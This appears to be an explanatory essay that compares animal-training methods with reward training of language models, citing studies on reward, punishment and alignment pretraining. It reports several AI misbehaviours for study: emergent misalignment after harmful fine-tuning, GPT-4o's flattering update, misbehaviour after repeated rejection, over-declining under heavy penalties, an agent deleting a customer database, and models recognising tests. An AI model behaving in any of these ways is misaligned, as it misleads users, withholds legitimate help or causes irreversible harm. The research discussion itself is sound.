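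Some training may make good behavior harder to disrupt. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits, then tested whether its behavior held up under pressure. They first added instructions telling the model to play a character. One character gave bad medical guidance, another gave mental health responses that OpenAI's rules forbid, and a third was a careful medical helper. The table shows average scores on five health and mental health evaluations, where higher is better.

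| Instructions | Baseline model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical character | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental health character | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical character | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful characters lowered the trait-trained model's scores much less than the other model's. The careful character raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait training had not just made the model ignore instructions. Both models had received equal amounts of reward training, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. In Nevin's terms, the harmful instructions are a disruption other than extinction, and frequent reward protects pigeons' behavior against such disruptions. But the experiment did not vary how often good behavior earned reward, so it does not show that momentum theory applies to models.

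In the second test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall before reward training | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

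The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly, at least on HealthBench, but the bad behavior mostly didn't spread to other subjects. So the result is more encouraging about preventing emergent misalignment than about protecting a specific behavior from training that directly opposes it.

The comparison model in this second test had no reward training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reward training might entrench good behavior, so they cannot attribute the persistence to the beneficial traits. To separate the two explanations, they would have to apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the baseline model from the first test. They also call the evidence preliminary because the test needs repeating with other models and other kinds of harmful data.

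### Should models get intermittent reward?

Thinning out rewards makes little sense for a model whose weights will be fixed after training. The partial reinforcement effect seems to depend on whether the learner notices that rewards have ended. A deployed model can't detect that change, because rewards usually weren't part of its input even during training.

Randomly withholding reward during training mostly adds noise. For example, a grader might score four answers, two right and two wrong, and reward each right answer with a probability of only one half.

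| What the grader rewards | How often | Advantages of the two right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right answers | 25% | +1, +1 |
| One of them | 50% | +1.73, −0.58 |
| Neither | 25% | 0, 0 |

On average, a right answer gets an advantage of about 0.54 instead of 1. The model still learns to favor right answers, but more slowly, and some updates make a right answer less likely.

Randomly withholding rewards on prompts the model has already mastered makes the algorithm favor some right answers over others for no reason. This could cause the wording to drift without making the behavior last any longer.

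This argument is based on how the algorithm works, not on an experiment comparing intermittent with continuous reward in a language model. It also has an exception for models that receive signs of success as they work, such as passing tests or a user's thanks. A model that had always received such signs in training might behave differently when they stopped, much like the simulated agent that tracked the time since its last reward. Training for these models should therefore include long stretches of good work without such signs. The developer can still score all of that work, because only the visible signs need to be intermittent.

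As a way to make behavior last in a model with fixed weights, then, intermittent reward fails to carry over.

### If models keep learning after release

If a model kept updating its weights in use, its users' reactions would become part of the contingency. Good behavior would not fade just from lack of reward, unless a penalty pulled the model back toward an older reference model. But it would weaken whenever users rewarded something else more. Asking clarifying questions might persist if it saved users time, but giving honest answers that disappointed them might not, for much the same reason that sharing a cookie is hard to maintain.

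Natural consequences can trap a model in bad behavior as easily as in good behavior. Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, although the model learned in an ordinary update rather than continuously. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated GPT-4o flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update's changes, including the new reward, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

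*Alignment Fine-Tuning* suggests two safeguards for models that learn from their users. One is a fixed "teacher" model that monitors the learning model and occasionally rewards or penalizes it, which amounts to permanent booster training. Here occasional reward does make sense, because it reduces the amount of grading needed. The teacher would have to act at unpredictable times, and its rewards would have to outweigh those that users gave in between.

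The other safeguard divides each weight into three parts. One stays as it was at release, one adapts quickly to a user and soon fades, and one changes slowly and fades very slowly. The post compares the quick part to a dog learning that it can steal food at today's barbecue without concluding that it always can. Fading limits how far steady feedback can push the weights, but the original behavior may still be lost, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect. A developer would still need to test regularly whether the model behaves as it did at release, and be able to restore the earlier weights if that behavior weakened.

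## Practices that depend on the learner being an animal

Intermittent reward is one of several established practices that depend on a feature of animal learners. Others depend on hunger, pain, youth, or the fact that an animal lives only once. Only some of these features have a working counterpart in a model.

### Hunger and the value of a reward

Grain is a poor reward for a pigeon that has just eaten. Behavior analysts use the term "motivating operation" for an event, such as that meal, that changes the value of a reward. According to *Analyzing motivating functions of consumer behavior*, a motivating operation makes a consequence more or less effective as a reward. It also immediately makes behavior that has produced that consequence more or less likely. A thirsty rat, for example, works harder for water and also goes straight to where it has found water before.

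*Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule* estimated how long a single food reward kept rats active. The estimate fell substantially when the rats could eat freely in their home cages. Experimenters keep their animals hungry, and dog owners train before dinner, because food motivates an animal less when it has already eaten.

Food deprivation may help an animal learn a task but then impair its performance once it has learned. In *Performance in a GO/NOGO perceptual task*, mice had to respond to one signal and hold back for another. Even after learning the task, deprived mice did poorly at the start of a session, while a mouse fed beforehand told the signals apart well throughout.

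A model has no appetite, so it can't become sated partway through a session. The practice of making a reward more effective still applies, but in a different form. A developer can increase the step size to give every reward more effect, or give one kind of reward more weight in the total score so that it counts for more than another. Under GRPO, multiplying every reward by the same number makes no difference, since scores of 100, 100, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

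### Punishment

In behavior analysis, a punisher is any consequence that makes the behavior it follows less frequent. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* notes that even a kiss can be one. By this definition, a negative advantage is punishment, and GRPO assigns one in every group with unequal scores, because at least one response must score below the group's average.

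Researchers have long disagreed about how punishment works in animals. In 1944 William Estes reported that adding electric shocks to extinction suppressed a behavior faster, but that the behavior increased again when the shocks stopped. Many took this to mean that punishment suppresses behavior only temporarily. Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested in 1966 that the shocks might instead act as a cue. If shocks come only when food doesn't, the end of the shocks could signal that food is available again.

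Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, tested whether shocks change behavior by acting as cues or by being unpleasant. They introduced and removed shocks at different times in three groups of animals. They found some evidence for the cue explanation in one group, which had first earned food without shocks and then received shocks when the food ended. Every other change in behavior seemed to happen because something unpleasant had started or stopped.

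Trainers usually avoid punishment because of its side effects. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists escape, aggression, stress and anxiety, but notes recent research suggesting they are less widespread than people believed. Punishment can also reward the punisher. For example, a parent who shouts gets a moment of quiet, and so shouts more often.

In *Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment*, Azrin, Hake and colleagues (1965) gave their subjects a way to escape the situation in which responding was punished. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, unpleasant events, and cues that predict them, can also suppress unrelated rewarded behavior and make animals more likely to attack, even when attacking gains them nothing else. Merely ending a reward can produce physical aggression without any pain,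 as it did in experiments Azrin (1981) recalls in *This Week’s Citation Classic*.

### What a negative advantage does

When the algorithm penalizes a response, the others gain probability. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how the update divides this gain. (By "negative reinforcement" they mean penalizing wrong answers, which behavior analysts would call punishment.) Suppose a model is choosing the next token, and it picks a wrong one that had a probability of 50%. The right token had 40% and another wrong one had 10%. The push on each token's score is then proportional to these numbers:

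| Token | Probability | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, chosen and penalized | 50% | −0.25 |
| Right | 40% | +0.20 |
| Wrong, not chosen | 10% | +0.05 |

The penalty pushes the right token up four times as much as the other wrong token only because the right token was already four times as likely. If their probabilities were reversed, the penalty would mostly push up the other wrong token.

Zhu and colleagues then trained models on mathematics problems using only the penalties. One of them, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0% of test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after full GRPO. Training it only on its right answers brought no improvement. Animal trainers would not expect penalties alone to work, since an animal that has only been punished often gets stuck. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* explains that the animal knows it did the wrong thing but not what the right thing would be. A model can't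 get stuck like this, because it always has a next most likely response, and in these experiments that response was often good.

Penalties also have side effects in models, but different ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used questions that a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes didn't. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, measured how the probability of the correct answers changed, and restored the original weights before the next question. The correct answers became barely more likely on some questions and less likely on others. In many of these cases, the answers marked wrong were nearly correct, or were correct but in the wrong format, so penalizing them also penalized the steps they shared with the correct answers.

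Removing the penalties made the right answers gain much more on many questions, but a model trained without penalties did 1.3% worse on average. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening the penalties only on the shared steps. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyzes the same problem in models that use search tools. The damage is greatest when the wrong response closely resembles a right one and started with a low probability.

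Something like escape can also occur without fear. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is right more than half the time. If a wrong answer scores −3, the threshold rises to 75%. Heavy penalties for mistakes therefore tend to make a model decline more often, which is good for questions about medical doses but bad for harmless requests. As in animal training, the remedy is to reward a good alternative.

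Punishment works on a model without causing the fear it can cause in an animal, but the developer has to check which other responses become more likely and which correct ones become less likely.

### Rejection in a conversation

The emotional side effects do have a counterpart when the disapproval reaches the model as text. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), language models working on impossible puzzles produced increasingly distressed responses as users kept telling them they were wrong. When neutral messages such as "Continue" replaced the rejections, the distress scores stayed flat even though the puzzles were still impossible, so the negative feedback triggered the distress, not the lack of progress.

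*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that repeated rejection can also change what a model does. A model misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral messages. The effect did not carry over to an arithmetic task. Training the model on both its own correct solutions, narrated calmly, and episodes in which it found and fixed an error reduced its frustration after rejection.

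These rejections didn't change the model's weights, so they aren't punishment in the sense of a training update. They are closer to a motivating operation, an event that temporarily changes how the learner behaves. The model probably learned this reaction in pretraining, since people rarely sound calm when they write about being told they are wrong seven times in a row. This doesn't settle whether the model feels anything. A developer who trains models on long conversations should keep corrections matter-of-fact, or at least check how the model behaves after harsh ones.

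### Clicks, tokens and reward models

A conditioned reinforcer is a signal that works as a reward because it has been paired with another reward. Skinner paired a clicking sound with food for rats, then taught them to press a lever using only the click as a reward. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020) point out in *What's in a Click?* that each click without food also weakened the click as a reward. Tokens work in a similar way. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, five monkeys learned to exchange three kinds of object, each for a different food.

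Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues found 34 studies of such signals in practical animal training but could combine the results of only six, with 23 animals in total. Clicker training had a medium effect compared with periods of no training, which doesn't show that the click adds anything to the food. In one of the studies, dogs learned slightly better when food followed every click than when it followed every second click. This is weak evidence against making the food intermittent while the animal is still learning.

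The click bridges the delay between an animal's behavior and its food, a delay that a training algorithm doesn't have. But people can't score millions of responses, so developers often ask them to compare a limited number and train a reward model to predict their preferences. The model's predictions then serve as the reward, standing in for human approval as a token stands in for food.

A monkey trained with tokens stops valuing them once they can no longer be exchanged for anything. A frozen reward model gives the same scores even if they no longer match human judgments, so the developer has to keep checking it against new judgments.

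Some algorithms have an even closer counterpart to the click. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of REINFORCE with a second network, called a value function, that predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. The update depends on how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. Related algorithms also credit each step with the rise in the prediction. If a step in a proof raises the predicted chance of success from 30% to 80%, it immediately receives a credit of 0.5, much as a click signals to a dog that it is on the right track. GRPO has no value function, so it lacks this information. Conditioned reinforcers therefore carry over in altered form, and both the click and the value function are useful only to the extent that they predict reward accurately.

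### One life or many samples

An animal can't take the same test twice under the same conditions, because by the second attempt it is a little less hungry and has already learned something. Redd and Birnbrauer, for example, had to stop all rewards and wait for the children's behavior to fade before they could swap the two adults. Trainers also work hard to prevent a frightening first experience, because nobody can erase it.

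GRPO draws all its answers to a prompt from the same weights, so no answer affects another. A developer can let a model make a terrible mistake in one answer, and the model can learn from how that answer compares with the others. If a whole training run goes wrong, the developer can restore an earlier copy of the model. Model training doesn't need precautions that exist only because an animal's learning history can't be erased.

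When a deployed agent deletes a customer's database, the loss is permanent, and there are no other samples in which the database survived. Training in a resettable environment does not teach the model to take special care with such actions unless the grader penalizes them as irreversible.

### Training when young

*Alignment Fine-Tuning* first recommends starting early. It reports that newly weaned rats learn to tell arbitrary signals apart quickly and reliably, while adult rats do so slowly and unreliably, and that puppies learn obedience more easily and durably than adult dogs. The post gives no data for this, but sensitive periods are well established for some abilities. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that closing one of a kitten's eyes for its first few months left it almost blind in that eye, while closing an adult cat's eye for as long had little effect.

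An older animal has a more mature brain and more experience than a younger one. The post favors maturation as the explanation. It speculates that young mammals' brains are especially changeable while they depend on their parents, then become less changeable so that the parents' lessons last. It also suggests that a brain that has learned less is easier to train, which would be an effect of the order of learning.

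A model doesn't mature as an animal does. Long training can make a network harder to change, but because of what it has been trained on, not its age. Developers also usually reduce the step size during pretraining, which resembles the decline in how readily a growing animal changes, but they can increase it again at any time. The order of training can still matter, as it did for Brown and Young's maze agents and in Geodesic's toy model, where a slight early lead decided which of two equally good responses took over.

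The post proposes rewarding good behavior as soon as a model shows any, repeating this throughout training, and then freezing most of the weights. The closest experiments use text instead of reward. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and made about 1% of the data added documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions about situations the documents weren't written to cover, it fell from 40% to 6%.

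The documents clearly helped, but their timing made little difference. After further training on safety and helpfulness, a model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time. A model that had seen them only in the last 1% of its basic training, and in about a tenth of the quantity, chose badly 15.2% of the time. Each result comes from a single run, so the two-point gap could be due to chance.

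Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that early lessons persist. Two models received the same further training, but only one had been trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems throughout pretraining. That model ended up making bad choices less often than the other.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more finely. They introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. The data was mainly harmful web text rewritten to explain the harm, along with examples of refusals. In one version they also tagged unsafe text, which let them run a search that drops continuations likely to lead to the tag.

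| When they tested the model | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, with the search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |

An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on the most safety data were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

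Neither team rewarded the model's own behavior early in training, so the post's proposal is untested. But the experiments count against its more general premise that alignment training works best when it comes first. To find out whether what matters is the order of training or how easily the model changes, a developer could train four copies on the same amount of alignment data, one for each combination of early or late training and large or small step size. If the early copies did better than late copies with the same step size, that would be an effect of order. If step size explained the difference, a developer could get the benefits of early training at any point by adjusting the step size.

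### What no animal trainer can do

Tice and colleagues changed a model's behavior by training it on text about other AI systems. A dog can't learn from a description of how other dogs behave. Because a model has learned from human text, a developer can teach it with explanations and with examples of situations too dangerous or rare to stage.

Because models can be copied, experimenters can compare learners with identical histories. Reynolds's two pigeons came to respond to different cues, and nobody can know how much their earlier lives contributed to the difference. Tice and colleagues started several versions of their model from one saved copy, so those versions had identical histories up to that point. Deng and colleagues restored the same weights after every update, which gave them an identical learner for each question. A developer can use the same method to compare two training practices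 directly.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell safe from unsafe text using only the model's internal activity. The probes worked best on models that had received the safety data from the start, but those models were not the safest when they generated text normally. A model can represent a distinction clearly even if that distinction has little influence on what it does, so researchers still need to test its behavior.

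The most useful advantage of testing a model instead of an animal may be the number of tests it allows. Tice and colleagues presented 4,174 scenarios in eight versions each, or more than 33,000 answers per model. Long before the end, an animal would be tired and full, and the tests themselves would have retrained it. If a model misbehaves in one situation in a thousand, 100 randomly chosen tests have about a 10% chance of catching it, and 4,174 have a 98% chance. That many tests would still almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million, which would happen about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

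The scenarios also have to resemble real use. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than working through a long task, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may recognize the test. Testing in thousands of situations is much better than a trainer's few trips to the park, but researchers still have to think about which situations to include.

### Training a dog or breeding one

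Some writers think it is a mistake to compare reward training to animal training at all. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* argues that developers use reward to select a model's weights and never give it to the model. It compares reward training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing those that don't. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, but "No dog ever gets given a biscuit." *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also uses the breeding analogy, which it prefers to natural selection because a breeder chooses the animals' surroundings as developers choose training data.

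*Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) similarly argues from the results of training that reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than conditioning, because it needs a huge number of attempts and produces behavior that breaks down when the environment changes slightly. This argument fits agents that start from random weights better than it fits current language models. For example, OpenAI's trait-trained model improved on most of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues had built separately from its training data.

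The case against comparing reward-trained models to animals is strong. A pigeon sees its grain and can come to expect it, but a model usually never observes its reward. A developer who thinks of the model as an animal may look for a motive behind what is only a habit, or copy a practice, such as intermittent reward, that works on animals for reasons that don't apply to the model.

Breeding is also an inaccurate picture. A breeder waits for useful variation and picks whole animals, while the update rule calculates how to change each weight in a single network, which keeps what it has learned when it goes on to the next prompt. Switching to breeding would also leave most of the practical problems unchanged. A breeder who keeps only the dogs that sit when told still doesn't know whether their descendants respond to the word or to the raised hand that always came with it. To find out, the breeder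 has to say the word without raising a hand, as Jenkins and Harrison or Rincover and Koegel would have advised.

Behavior analysts also define reinforcement by its effect on behavior, so the learner doesn't have to want anything, and a positive advantage fits the definition as well as food does. The objection that a model isn't an animal has more force when predicting how far a behavior will spread, because a model has already learned from a large part of what people have written before reward training begins, and research on pigeons gave no reason to expect emergent misalignment.
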